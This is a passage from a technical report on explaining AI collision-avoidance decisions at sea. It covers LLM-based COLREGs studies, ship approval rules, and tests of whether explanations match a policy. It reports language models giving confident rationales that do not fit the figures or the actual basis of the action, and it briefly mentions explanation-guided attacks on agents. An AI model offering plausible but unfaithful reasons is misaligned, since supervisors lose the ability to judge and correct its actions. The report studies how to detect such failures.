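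The system showed its main advantage over fixed rules when the researchers told it that fishing nets had suddenly appeared to starboard. The small model still proposed a starboard turn, but the large model rejected it and recommended slowing down or stopping, a response nobody had programmed. IXDSS has no rule for fishing nets because its rules concern pairs of ships.

The reasons were less dependable than the manoeuvres. When another ship was overtaking, both models recommended turning to port, to a heading of 348 degrees. The small model's reason was that own ship's action alone could not remove the risk, and the large model's was that relying on the other ship alone would not be enough. Only the large model's reason supports a turn by a stand-on ship under Rule 17.

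Ma and colleagues also gave the calculated figures to a version of DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, without training it for navigation. In one case it placed a ship to starboard although she was to port in the text, a mistake that can reverse which ship must give way. They report that their trained model made no such errors, but give no count. Their model took about 15 seconds per decision, compared with 58 for DeepSeek.

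Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem (2025), in *Large Language Model-based Decision-making for COLREGs*, used GPT-4 without any maritime training. They wrote the collision rules into the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each request. Every second, the prompt also gives the target's heading relative to own ship, the range, the DCPA, the TCPA and a risk score calculated from the last three. The model returns a rule, an action and a short explanation, and a conventional program steers the ship to carry out the action. They showed four simulated encounters, each with one target, and judged that own ship followed the rules in all four.

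*CORALL* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem, 2026) describes their later system, which uses a smaller OpenAI model and can handle several targets. It avoided collisions in all 22 encounters of a standard test set, with up to three targets at once. The researchers judged compliance from the ship's behaviour and did not ask mariners to assess the manoeuvres.

They also counted correct decisions in two of the encounters. With the complete system, 97 per cent were correct in a head-on encounter and 85 per cent in one with three targets. The ship can survive a wrong decision because the system makes a new one a second later. But an officer who looks at the screen during that second would read bad advice with a confident explanation.

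*Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* (Silwal and Dubey, 2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude in five multi-vessel encounters, running each condition ten times. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek's results depended on how clear the prompt was. All three had difficulty following the COLREGs. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) extends the approach to models that also interpret images, using them to detect hazards and choose safety manoeuvres.

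### Explanations that do not fit the figures

The two papers by Agyei and colleagues print five explanations next to the figures in the prompts. Four of the explanations do not fit those figures.

| Encounter | Model's explanation | Figures in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from port | Risk is manageable | Risk, range and TCPA all past the limits set as critical |
| Head-on | Immediate action required | TCPA of −9 seconds, so the closest point has passed |
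| One ship ahead, one crossing | Second ship has a risk of 0.65 | First ship 0.65, second ship 0.62 |
| Three ships | Third ship is 0.47 miles away | First ship 0.47 miles, third ship 0.50 miles |

Some of these may be misprints. The head-on message probably results from the risk formula, which ignores the sign of the TCPA and so treats a ship that has just passed like one about to arrive.

The message about manageable risk is the most revealing, because the model may have determined own ship's duty first and then generated wording to match. In the fifth explanation, where own ship had to give way, the model described a range of 432 metres as critical. In the crossing from port, where she had to stand on, it described the risk as manageable at 407 metres. The second encounter was less urgent in one respect, since its TCPA was 53 seconds instead of 17, but the shorter range cannot explain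 the milder wording.

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on what comes before it. In *CORALL*, the model writes the rule first, then the action, then the explanation, so the rule may have influenced the action but the explanation cannot have.

Agyei and colleagues also removed the DCPA, the TCPA or the range from the risk score. This made no difference in the head-on encounter, and with three targets the share of correct decisions fell only from 85 to 80 per cent. They conclude that the model can compensate by using the encounter's geometry. The explanations still present the risk score as a main reason for the action.

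### If a language model narrated a learned policy

No published system appears to use a language model to explain a collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Autonomous unmanned surface vehicle docking using large language model guide reinforcement learning* (2025) combines the two techniques, but it uses the language model to guide the learner, not to explain it. Outside shipping, *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, by Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, assesses how well language models explain reinforcement-learning agents.

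A basic narrator would be easy to build. A program would send the language model the positions, the DCPA, the TCPA and the policy's manoeuvre, and ask for the reason. In the worked crossing, where own ship turns to starboard, the model would probably answer that she is giving way to a ship on her starboard side under Rule 15. An officer could check the bearing, the rule and the turn and find them all correct, but the claim that the rule caused the turn could still be false.

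The narrator could not tell, because different policies can give it the same information. For example, if the two ships are on a collision course, a policy trained with the Osaka reward and one behind Krasowski and Althoff's mask both turn 27 degrees to starboard.

| | Osaka reward | Action mask |
|---|---|---|
| Text the narrator receives | Target to starboard, own ship turns to starboard | The same |
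| Likely explanation | Rule 15 | Rule 15 |
| Actual basis | Lower expected penalty | Crossing rule excluded every other kind of action |
| Same target from port | Reward still favours a turn | Own ship must hold her course |

The same sentence is true of one policy and false of the other. Even if own ship later turned for a target on her port side, the narrator's explanation might not reveal the error, because it could cite the part of Rule 17 that lets a stand-on ship act when the other ship does not. The regulations contain enough exceptions to justify many manoeuvres afterwards.

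In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error in a simulated search-and-rescue task. They had scripted the agents, so they knew the agents' true strategies. One strategy was to clear rubble as soon as it appeared, and another was to explore every room first. The researchers chose moments when both strategies led to the same action and asked GPT-4 to explain it, with 20 samples for each strategy.

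| Information about the agent's behaviour | Strategy correct, clearing first | Strategy correct, exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0% |
| Examples of its past actions | 60% | 0% |
| Path through a decision tree imitating it | 90% | 90% |

Without information about the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 never identified the exploring strategy. It tended to give the more obvious purpose for a rescue robot, much as a language model explaining a ship's manoeuvres would tend to give the textbook rule. Lay participants also struggled to recognise invented facts.

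Several of the models in these studies are now old, and newer ones would probably confuse port and starboard less often. But the text given to the narrator would still not contain the policy's reason, and greater accuracy about the COLREGs might only make a wrong reason more convincing.

### Tying the sentence to the policy

The decision tree helped because it gave GPT-4 information about how the agent behaved. But the tree is a surrogate, like the one for the docking agent, and the language model would restate any mistake in the tree as a fluent sentence. Even when given the correct path, GPT-4 named the exploring agent's specific goal in only 35 per cent of the ambiguous cases.

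*Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains the explaining model and leaves the agent's decision out of the prompt, so that the model cannot simply restate it. For a ship, the model would have to write an explanation that points to the turn without being told what the turn was. This makes empty explanations less likely, but an explanation that only cited Rule 15 would still point to the correct turn in every crossing from starboard, so the training would need crossings from port as well.

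A stricter approach is to let the narrator use only quantities that a program has calculated from the policy. For the worked crossing and the Osaka reward, the program might run the policy in a few variations and produce this record:

- own ship turns 5 degrees to starboard
- without the target, she would hold her course
- with the same target coming from port, she would also turn
- no rule has excluded any action

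The narrator could use this to write "Turning 5 degrees to starboard for the crossing ship. Would also turn for the same ship from port." Citing Rule 15 instead would have hidden both facts.

Instructing a language model to use only the record would not be enough, since the model can fail to follow the instruction. A second program could compare every number and ship in the sentence with the record, which would catch figures attached to the wrong ship. It could also block any claim that a rule caused the turn unless an action mask had recorded the exclusion. Vaguer causal claims, such as "to be on the safe side", would be harder to catch.

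The language model has so little freedom left that a template could write the first message just as well. A language model would be more useful for follow-up questions, such as what own ship would do if the target slowed down. The program would have to run the policy again with a slower target and add the result to the record, because otherwise the answer would be a guess.

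## How collision-avoidance software is approved

A ship's flag state has to approve collision-avoidance software before the owner can let it control a commercial ship. A classification society, a private organisation that inspects ships against technical rules, often does much of the checking. Inspectors mainly judge how the software steers, which they can do without knowing whether it uses a learned policy or a conventional planner.

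Japan has published its approval method in some detail. The government developed the rules while companies in MEGURI2040, a programme funded by the Nippon Foundation, were preparing four autonomous ships for commercial service.

### What the crew must be able to see

*自動運航船の安全基準・検査方法* ("Safety standards and inspection methods for autonomous ships"), from Japan's transport ministry (2025), covers systems that perceive, decide and steer without the crew's approval at each step. It would not cover a purely advisory program, such as Wärtsilä's AIM.

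The system must plan a route that complies with the collision regulations and work out whether own ship should give way or stand on. The plan must include the points where the ship will change course or speed, and its speed, heading and turning radius. The system must show the crew this plan and the reasons for the decision. Anyone supporting the navigation from shore must be able to see the same display.

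This comes close to a duty to explain every avoiding manoeuvre. But the requirement does not define "grounds" or specify how an inspector should check that the grounds on the screen determined the route. An inspector might well accept "Crossing from starboard, giving way under Rule 15", even from a policy trained with the Osaka reward, for which that explanation would be false.

The Osaka policy would also have no plan to display unless its designers simulated its future actions, and they would still need to find accurate reasons for the resulting track.

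The crew must be able to override the system at any time, and the developers must specify how long a handover takes. The system must also keep records for six months. These must include at least the rudder angle, alarms and handovers, but need not include the reason for each manoeuvre. After a near miss, an investigator might therefore be able to reconstruct what the ship did but not the reason the officer saw for it.

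### Four kinds of scenario

A second notice, also issued on 30 June 2025, describes how to test the planner, the part of the system that calculates avoidance routes. At a MEGURI2040 seminar on 29 June 2026, Midorikawa (2026) explained the four kinds of scenario on the ministry's behalf in *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*.

| Scenarios | What the planner faces |
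|---|---|
| Basic | 84 open-sea encounters, 17 with one other ship and 67 with two |
| Practical | Four common complications, such as a target that moves unexpectedly, and seven to select from, such as shallows or fishing boats |
| Real-sea | The geography and traffic of the waters where the ship will operate |
| Accident | Conditions taken from past accidents |

*Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes the test, in which the developer connects the planner to a fast simulator. For every scenario, the simulator calculates own ship's track and 13 metrics. These include the closest distance to the other ship, the distance when passing ahead of her, several risk scores, and the DCPA and TCPA over time. Two others, the maximum rate of turn and the change of heading per minute, help show whether the other ship would notice the manoeuvre.

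Experts then review the metrics, track plots and animations. These experts must have handled similar ships in waters like those where the ship will sail, and must also be pilots, accident investigators or instructors, or have a comparable background. The planner has to pass the basic scenarios before the experts consider the other three kinds of scenario.

If the experts cannot tell from an animation whether a run should pass, they replay it in a ship-handling simulator that reproduces the view from the bridge. According to the Japanese version of the slides, published by the Japan Ship Technology Research Association, they also view own ship's behaviour from the other ship. This may reveal a turn that leaves enough distance but would confuse the other ship's officer.

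A planner fails if it breaks the regulations or manoeuvres in an unacceptably dangerous way. An earlier draft for the ministry's working group also set a minimum for the closest distance. Kokubun's criteria set no such minimum, so much depends on the experts' judgement. The developers asked for a way to prevent experts from disagreeing about the same run.

Several of Kokubun's examples of failure involve two oncoming ships. In one, the planner avoids the first ship in a way that leaves less room to avoid the second. A critic that adds up separate scores for each ship, like the one in the Osaka system, could lead to this kind of mistake, and 67 of the 84 basic scenarios could expose it.

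The test simulator assumes that the sensor data are complete and accurate, so inspectors have to check the ship's perception separately. All 13 metrics concern the traffic and own ship's movements. None measures whether a supervisor understood the manoeuvre or would have caught a bad one, although under the ministry's standard the system and the crew are supposed to achieve the required functions together.

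Eight planners for the four ships went through the assessment between August 2025 and March 2026, and all passed. The Nippon Foundation (2026) reports that the ships have since passed the government's inspections and begun commercial voyages using automated navigation.

A ship gains full permission in stages. The shipping company NYK (2026) explains that the first certificate is for an "initial-stage autonomous ship", on which people must be involved in every task of the navigation system. The ship must pass a further inspection before it can operate as an autonomous ship with only its own crew on board.

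### A commercial test in the Netherlands

The Dutch research institute MARIN is developing a testbed for comparing collision-avoidance systems. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reports a trial of Robosys Automation's navigation software on this testbed. MARIN tested the software in 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV, including head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more targets. It also tested the software in dense recorded traffic, near fishing vessels, close to shore and in randomly generated encounters.

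Random encounters are a useful addition, because a developer cannot prepare for each one. But the report reads like the vendor's own account. It gives neither the performance scores it mentions nor the number of scenarios the software failed. Its headline uses the word "validates", while the text describes a testbed that will be able to validate systems "once mature". A buyer therefore learns much less from the trial than they would from a published pass or fail result.

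### What the international code requires

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, which is included in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), took effect for cargo ships on 1 July but is not mandatory. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the committee expects to set up a working group in December to plan a period for gathering experience with the code. IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

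Under the current code, the crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions as appropriate, and override it. They should have enough time and information to take over, and an alarm should show its cause on request. Remote operators should help validate the system in realistic cases before it receives its certificates. An owner could meet most of these provisions with a good transparency display.

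The code goes further in its chapter on software. Software should be "transparent and explainable" for as long as it is in use, including in how it reaches each kind of decision. The stated aim is to give the relevant people an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. Training and documentation could provide that without any explanation on the bridge, although the requirement could also mean that the system must explain every manoeuvre.

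The second reading seems closer to the text, since the provisions on oversight and software do not require the system to display a reason for each manoeuvre. The code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, but these are for analysing failures and incidents afterwards.

IMO intends the code to be technology-neutral. Its chapters on system design and software contain no separate rules for machine-learned components, so the same principles apply to a neural network as to a hand-written planner. After a major software update, the ship should have an additional survey. This would matter for a learned policy because retraining it to handle one encounter better could change its behaviour in many others, so an inspector would have good reason to rerun all the scenarios.

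### What the classification societies require

ClassNK inspected ships and systems for MEGURI2040. *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (Yamada, 2026) describes the notation ClassNK granted, AUTO-Nav2, which means that people monitor the automatic navigation. Even at ClassNK's highest level of autonomy, a person must always be able to override the system.

Suppliers must submit documents including a description of how people will use the system, a risk assessment, software test results and a manual. ClassNK has a separate qualification process for novel technology, in which its staff identify what is new and how it might fail. A learned policy would probably have to go through this process. Yamada's overview lists no requirement specific to machine learning and none to explain individual decisions, though the Japanese ministry's display rule still applies.

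DNV has its own rules for autonomous ships, so an owner cannot assume that a system approved by ClassNK would meet them. DNV's summary of the IMO meeting, *IMO MSC 111*, describes the new code as goal-based, meaning that it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves designers to choose how. Classification societies therefore have considerable room to decide what counts as sufficient explanation.

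### Does any approved ship steer by a learned policy?

Public descriptions of these systems do not show whether any approved or commercially used one steers by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Kokubun describes the eight Japanese planners only as devices that calculate routes using each company's own algorithm. MarineLink does not describe VOYAGER AI's method, and the name does not identify it because companies use "AI" for many kinds of software.

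ClassNK gave its first qualification for a novel technology to ARS, a planner from Japan Marine Science. Sea and Job's *ClassNK awards first technology qualification statement* describes ARS as software that predicts how its own ship and others will move and develops plans to avoid collisions and groundings. That sounds more like a conventional planner than a network that issues rudder orders, but such a planner could still contain learned parts.

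Approval depends on the routes a planner produces, so an officer can't tell from the certificate whether anyone could trace a manoeuvre to a rule or to a term in the planner's cost function. To find out, the officer would have to ask the manufacturer.

### The case for judging behaviour

Some mariners have good reasons for wanting approval to be based on how a system behaves. Nakamura (2025), president of the Japan Captains' Association, submitted a proposal to the ministry's working group, *国交省 自動運航船 安全基準・検査WG 委員からの提案* ("Proposal from a committee member"). Nakamura labels the manufacturers' systems "black box" and the test scenarios "white box", and asks for certification by objective criteria. Nakamura also says autonomous ships should reduce risk before a danger of collision arises, so that they do not alarm the ships they meet. The ministry's final standard includes similar requirements.

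Even a perfect explanation on own ship's bridge does not make a late or insufficient turn safer for the other ship. Inspectors can also apply the same test of manoeuvres to every kind of software. A fluent explanation, however, may be false and may persuade a supervisor to accept a bad manoeuvre. States license human officers partly by watching what they do, though examiners also ask candidates for their reasons.

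These are strong arguments for testing a system before it goes to sea. They are weaker when the ship meets a situation nobody tested, because the supervisor then has to judge the manoeuvre without the experts' assessment.

### What a finite set of scenarios leaves out

If inspectors drew 84 encounters at random, a planner that mishandles one encounter in 50 would have about an 18 per cent chance (0.98⁸⁴) of passing them all. If the planner mishandled one in 1,000, inspectors would need about 3,000 encounters to reduce its chance of passing to 5 per cent.

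The designers chose the Japanese basic scenarios to cover the main types of encounter, not at random, so passing all 84 is better evidence than this calculation suggests, provided the planner behaves similarly in the encounters between the tested ones. The 2020 policy described earlier gave way correctly to some crossing ships but passed ahead of those approaching from more than 45 degrees, and a test at 30 degrees would not have revealed the change.

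The number of possible encounters also grows quickly with each additional ship. If the planner's developers distinguish only 36 courses and three speeds for a target, there are 108 combinations for one ship, 5,778 different pairs and more than 200,000 sets of three. A simulator can run thousands of these, but captains cannot review them all. Kokubun expects assessors to automate the judging of one-on-one encounters using accumulated data from experts' decisions. Formal proofs can cover every encounter that meets their assumptions, but those behind Krasowski and Althoff's mask apply to only two ships.

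The Japanese assessors have noticed some of these gaps. Their chair, Imazu, wanted three versions of every basic scenario, including one in which the other ship behaves unexpectedly and leaves own ship cornered. That would increase the number of scenarios from 84 to 252.

Developers can also restrict the conditions in which the system may operate, and make it hand over to the crew when those conditions are no longer met. The ministry's examples of such conditions include the width of the waterway, the distance from shore, the weather and the density of traffic. An unusual arrangement of three ships in fine weather could meet every condition, so the system would not hand over and the supervisor would have to notice the problem.

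Zhang and colleagues argue that a neural network can be a black box to remote operators and nearby seafarers, and that systems should present their decisions, reasons and alternatives. In an untested encounter, a supervisor may see a dangerous turn in the planned track, but only an explanation that reflects how the policy actually decided would help them predict what it will do next. A false explanation would do the most harm in such an encounter, because no expert has already judged the manoeuvre.

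A faithful reason could also help after approval. In Japan, a captain or owner must report a system that behaves differently from its design documents, even without an accident. An officer can compare a rule-based planner's manoeuvre with the documented rule, but the documents for a learned policy may not specify what the ship should do in that encounter, so the officer may not know whether there is anything to report.

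Even the assessors wanted more than the simulation results. The government and ClassNK asked developers to prepare explanatory materials for the practical, real-sea and accident scenarios, though these may have been meant to explain the scenarios more than the planner's choices. The research association wanted a representative of the developer on standby during the evaluation. Under that proposal, the experts could ask the developer about a puzzling manoeuvre as well as replay it, whereas an officer at sea might have only a few minutes and the display.

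## Testing whether an explanation matches the policy

Watching every approval run would show an inspector how a planner steers, but not whether the reasons on its display determined the steering. To check that, a tester has to turn each reason into a prediction that could prove wrong. For instance, if the planner is turning own ship because of ship A, it should steer differently when ship A is not there.

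*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness in learned policies that produce a reasoning trace as well as an action. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from the recorded reasons and actions alone. Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter because the reason must be a working step in the computation that produces the action. The Osaka attention weights could meet this stricter standard because the actor uses them to calculate the rudder order, but the danger scores could not because they come from the critic, which the actor doesn't use to steer.

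### Removing the ship blamed for the turn

In a removal test, the tester saves the policy's observation at one moment, runs the policy on it and records the rudder order. The tester then deletes one ship's data, runs the policy again and compares the two orders. The Osaka actor suits this test because it trained with zero to six ships, so removing one still leaves a number it saw in training. The observation covers the current time step and the previous four, so the tester has to delete the ship from all five.

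Suppose own ship is turning to starboard. Ship A is crossing from starboard, ship B is approaching almost head-on, and ship C is overtaking on the starboard side. The display highlights A as the reason for the turn.

| Ships in the observation | Rudder order | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3° to starboard | – |
| B and C (A removed) | 2.5° to starboard | 0.5° less |
| A and C (B removed) | 0° | 3° less |
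| A and B (C removed) | 5° to starboard | 2° more |

Removing A barely changes the order, so the display has highlighted the wrong ship. Own ship is turning for B, and C is limiting the turn. The third row also shows that without B, own ship would put the rudder amidships even though A is still crossing. An officer who trusted the highlight would wrongly expect own ship to keep turning for A.

Removing a target can be informative even when the rudder order is zero, for example when own ship has already turned and is holding her new heading. If the order changes to port rudder when the tester removes a target, that target was keeping own ship off her route. But each order lasts only five seconds, so to test a reason for a whole manoeuvre, the tester should simulate the rest of the voyage with and without the target and compare the tracks.

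### When either ship is enough

Suppose two ships are crossing from starboard, one close behind the other, and own ship's policy orders 4 degrees of starboard rudder. Three policies could give that order for different reasons. The table shows how much starboard rudder each would order, depending on which ships are present.

| Ships present | Either ship is enough | Each ship adds half | Only the pair matters |
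|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| A only | 4° | 2° | 0° |
| B only | 4° | 2° | 0° |
| A and B | 4° | 4° | 4° |

With the first policy, removing only A or only B changes nothing, but removing both brings the rudder amidships. Single removals alone would wrongly suggest that the turn had nothing to do with either ship, so the tester has to try combinations too. With six ships, there are six single removals and 15 pairs, and testing every combination takes only 64 runs.

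With the third policy, removing either ship cancels the turn, so each looks like the sole cause. A display that highlighted only A would pass a test that removed only A, even though own ship turns only when both ships are present.

SHAP shares out credit using Shapley values, which take all the combinations into account. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can form a majority and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with two seats.

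In the ship example, the calculation adds the ships in both possible orders and averages each ship's effect. With the first policy, the ship added first contributes 4 degrees and the ship added second contributes nothing, so each averages 2. With the third policy, the ship added second contributes all 4 degrees, so each again averages 2. Each also gets 2 when each ship adds 2 degrees in either order. An officer who saw "A: 2°, B: 2°" could not tell whether own ship would turn 4, 2 or 0 degrees once A had passed.

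### Scenes the network has never met

Many policies accept a fixed number of ships, so the tester has to substitute other values for the missing ship's inputs. Using zeros would be a serious mistake with inputs like those of the Osaka policy, because a distance, DCPA and TCPA of zero describe a ship in collision with own ship at that moment. If the rudder then swung hard over, the tester would be measuring the response to an imaginary collision.

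A tester who moves a ship has to update every number that depends on the ship's position, and even then the scene may be unlike those the network was trained on. The Osaka training procedure seldom produced ships on nearly opposite courses, so a tester who turned a crossing ship into an oncoming one might learn little about how the policy handles ordinary traffic.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that the way a tester hides information can reverse the result. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The researchers hid a whole game frame, then uncovered about 1.2 per cent of the pixels at a time, starting with those a map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. In Pac-Man, the best method scored 1.7 when they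 hid the pixels with black, against 0.06 for random maps, but the same method scored −0.74 when they used random pixel values, worse than the random maps' −0.22.

For a ship policy, the tester could delete the target ship, move her far away or replace her with one that passes clear. If all three changes produce the same result, it is unlikely to be due to how the target was removed.

A tester can also move a target gradually until the policy's action changes. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this in games with a limited set of distinct situations. It finds the connected region in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes that alter the action. The search is exact and avoids the errors of a surrogate. At sea, a tester would first have to divide positions and courses into steps. A grid of 100 by 100 positions with 36 courses gives 360,000 situations for one target,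 but about 2 × 10³³ for six, so the search would be practical only if most of the traffic stayed fixed.

### The cost of staying realistic

Beechey and colleagues avoid impossible scenes by using only situations that the policy encounters, so a docking vessel would never appear both 10 metres from its berth and 200 metres from the quay. To hide an input, their method averages the policy's output over the situations that share the remaining inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the original version, runs the policy to estimate how often each situation occurs.

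This method can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. In the earlier docking example, the policy used the distance to the berth and ignored the distance to the quay, but the two were equal on every recorded approach, so the method would give them the same credit. Mixing distances from unrelated situations would correctly give the distance to the quay no credit, but it would require running the network on impossible scenes. Developers have to decide which error would do more harm.

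The calculation also requires a lot of computation. With six targets, the Osaka policy receives 63 numbers at each of five time steps, or 315 in total, which have more than 10⁹⁴ combinations. Treating each ship as a single unit reduces this to 64. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train an additional network to estimate the values. They prove that an ideally trained network would give exact values in the situations the policy visits, but this guarantee would not cover encounters that are new to the policy.

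Before choosing a test, the tester also has to know what the explanation is about. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier uses of Shapley values often confused them. For the Osaka policy, these are the rudder order, the voyage that follows and the critic's scores. Because the critic adds up its scores, deleting a ship from its input always changes the total by exactly that ship's score. This test therefore cannot fail, and it gives no information about why the actor moved the rudder.

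### What happened when researchers tested saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on learned agents and found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps. Only three of these claims had more direct experimental support, and none of those three were among the nine that relied on attention.

The researchers then tested some explanations by changing the game. In Amidar, where the player has to avoid enemies, the maps seemed to mark nearby enemies most strongly, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent had learned to watch for them. But when the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and marking stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

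The maps also highlighted the score on the screen. When Atrey and colleagues altered the score, the agent played worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the maps changed little. The researchers conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot confirm them.

Those agents received images, in which an enemy is a patch of pixels that the network may not treat as one object. Ship policies like the Osaka one receive a separate set of numbers for each target, so the same experiment would be much easier to run on them. It is similarly tempting to accept a plausible explanation, though, because an officer expects a collision-avoidance policy to respond to close ships, and a plot that marks close ships will look right whether or not they affected the rudder.

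### Randomising the network

A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on the policy at all. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and produces the explanation again after each step. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot reflect anything the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Two of the methods they tried, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps for a network with random weights as for the trained network. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without any training.

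A display that colours ships by their DCPA would fail in the same way. Its colours would stay the same even if the actor's weights became random and own ship began to steer erratically. This does not matter if the officer knows that the colours describe the traffic, but it does if the display presents them as the policy's reasons.

Randomising the Osaka actor would change the attention weights but leave the critic unchanged. In the same situation, the danger scores could change only because the critic would be scoring a different rudder order. Since that order lasts five seconds, the danger plot would probably look nearly the same, even though the network steering the ship would have lost everything it learned in training.

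Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 situations from each. One method's explanations changed little when they randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the action. The method added up changes in the scores of all the actions. When the researchers modified it to measure only the chosen action's score, its explanations became much more sensitive to that layer. An explanation of a turn to starboard should likewise measure what affects the score for that turn, rather than the scores of all possible actions.

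Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation matches the policy. An attention display would pass even if its highlights were misleading, because randomizing the actor's weights would change the attention weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also shows that the result depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed in tasks built so that one known object determined the answer.

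Developers could build a similar task for ships by writing a simple controller that turns only for the nearest ship to starboard, training a network to copy it exactly, and checking whether an explanation method identifies that ship. The test would show whether the method can find a known reason, though a policy trained by trial and error may have reasons that are harder to find.

### The dispute over attention

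Researchers working on language have disagreed about whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace shuffled the attention weights in networks that process text, and searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same output. They often found some, and argued that the original weights therefore could not be the reason for the output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a trained network would not necessarily produce the substitute weights, and that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

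A tester could try the same swap on the Osaka actor. Suppose each of two ships has a single number as its feature, and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If both features are 2, the weighted average is 2 whatever the weights, so the highlighted ship matters no more than the other. If the features are 2 and −2, swapping the weights changes the average from 1.6 to −1.6, and the rudder might move the other way.

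A large change would show that the weights affected the rudder order at that moment, but not which ship caused the turn. The tester would still need to remove ships to find that out, but removing one also changes the attention weights on the others. If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the raw scores stay the same, removing the first ship raises the other two weights to 0.67 and 0.33. The rudder may then move partly because the remaining ships count for more than three times as much as before.

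### Surrogates in rare, close encounters

The basic test of a surrogate is fidelity. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures this as the percentage of situations in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. As the earlier example with an overtaking ship showed, a surrogate can match the policy in over 99 per cent of situations but in none of the rare ones, so a tester should report fidelity in close encounters separately.

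With rudder angles, the tester must also decide what counts as a match. If the tolerance is one degree, 0.4 degrees to port matches 0.4 degrees to starboard, even though the two orders turn the ship in opposite directions. The comparison should therefore include the direction of the turn and, over a longer simulation, which side the ships pass on.

Close encounters are hard to collect because a good policy avoids them. Even if the surrogate matches the policy in 60 out of 60 such encounters, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 5 per cent. The tester can start simulations with ships already close together, but those scenes may again lie outside the training data. A surrogate can also match every command and still give the wrong reason, like the one that confused the berth with the quay.

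Shefin, Rahman and colleagues apply a related test to safety-critical agents in *xSRL*. They train two critics to explain a finished policy, one for its task and one for its risk of breaking a safety constraint. These critics are separate from the policy, so they can be wrong about it. The researchers report risk-estimation errors below 33.5 per cent, even when they attacked the agent. An error near that limit could matter a great deal to a supervisor deciding which of two ships needs attention first.

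They also used the explanations to choose when to attack. At an attack rate of 50 per cent, the agent's safety fell by about 72 per cent. If the risk scores were unrelated to the policy's weak points, attacks guided by them should do no more damage than attacks at random moments. A developer could test a ship's danger scores by comparing guided and random attacks in simulation.

### When two methods agree

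Comparing two explanations takes little work, since the tester doesn't have to alter any scenes. The two measures of intention in the Osaka preprint diverged for five minutes, which was a useful warning but did not show which measure was wrong. To find out which ships affected the rudder, a tester could remove each ship in turn at each of the 60 time steps. With six ships, this would take at most 360 extra runs.

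Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they depend on the same part of the system. The Osaka priorities and both versions of the intention index use the critic's scores, so an error in those scores could make all three highlight the same wrong ship.

Tests of faithfulness can disagree as well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such tests down into what they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. Changing only how the results are combined can reverse a ranking. Suppose a policy can order up to 5 degrees of rudder either way, and a tester uses two explanation methods to predict its orders in 100 encounters. Method X is wrong by 1 degree every time. Method Y is right 95 times, but five times it predicts full port rudder when the policy orders full starboard, an error of 10 degrees. Y has the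 smaller average error, at half a degree, but most supervisors would be safer with X.

### Asking officers to predict the next turn

Officers can help test an explanation by predicting what the policy will do. The researcher stops a simulated encounter before own ship acts and asks the officers which way it will turn, how far and when. Only some of the officers have the explanation.

The encounters must include some in which the policy departs from the rules. Otherwise, officers can predict every turn from their training alone. The invented results below are for a policy that turns even when it should stand on.

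| Information for the officers | Correct in 10 textbook encounters | Correct in 10 other encounters |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9 | 3 |
| Message citing Rule 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Faithful explanation | 9 | 7 |

A test with only the textbook encounters would show no difference between the three, but the other encounters show that the false message is worse than no message.

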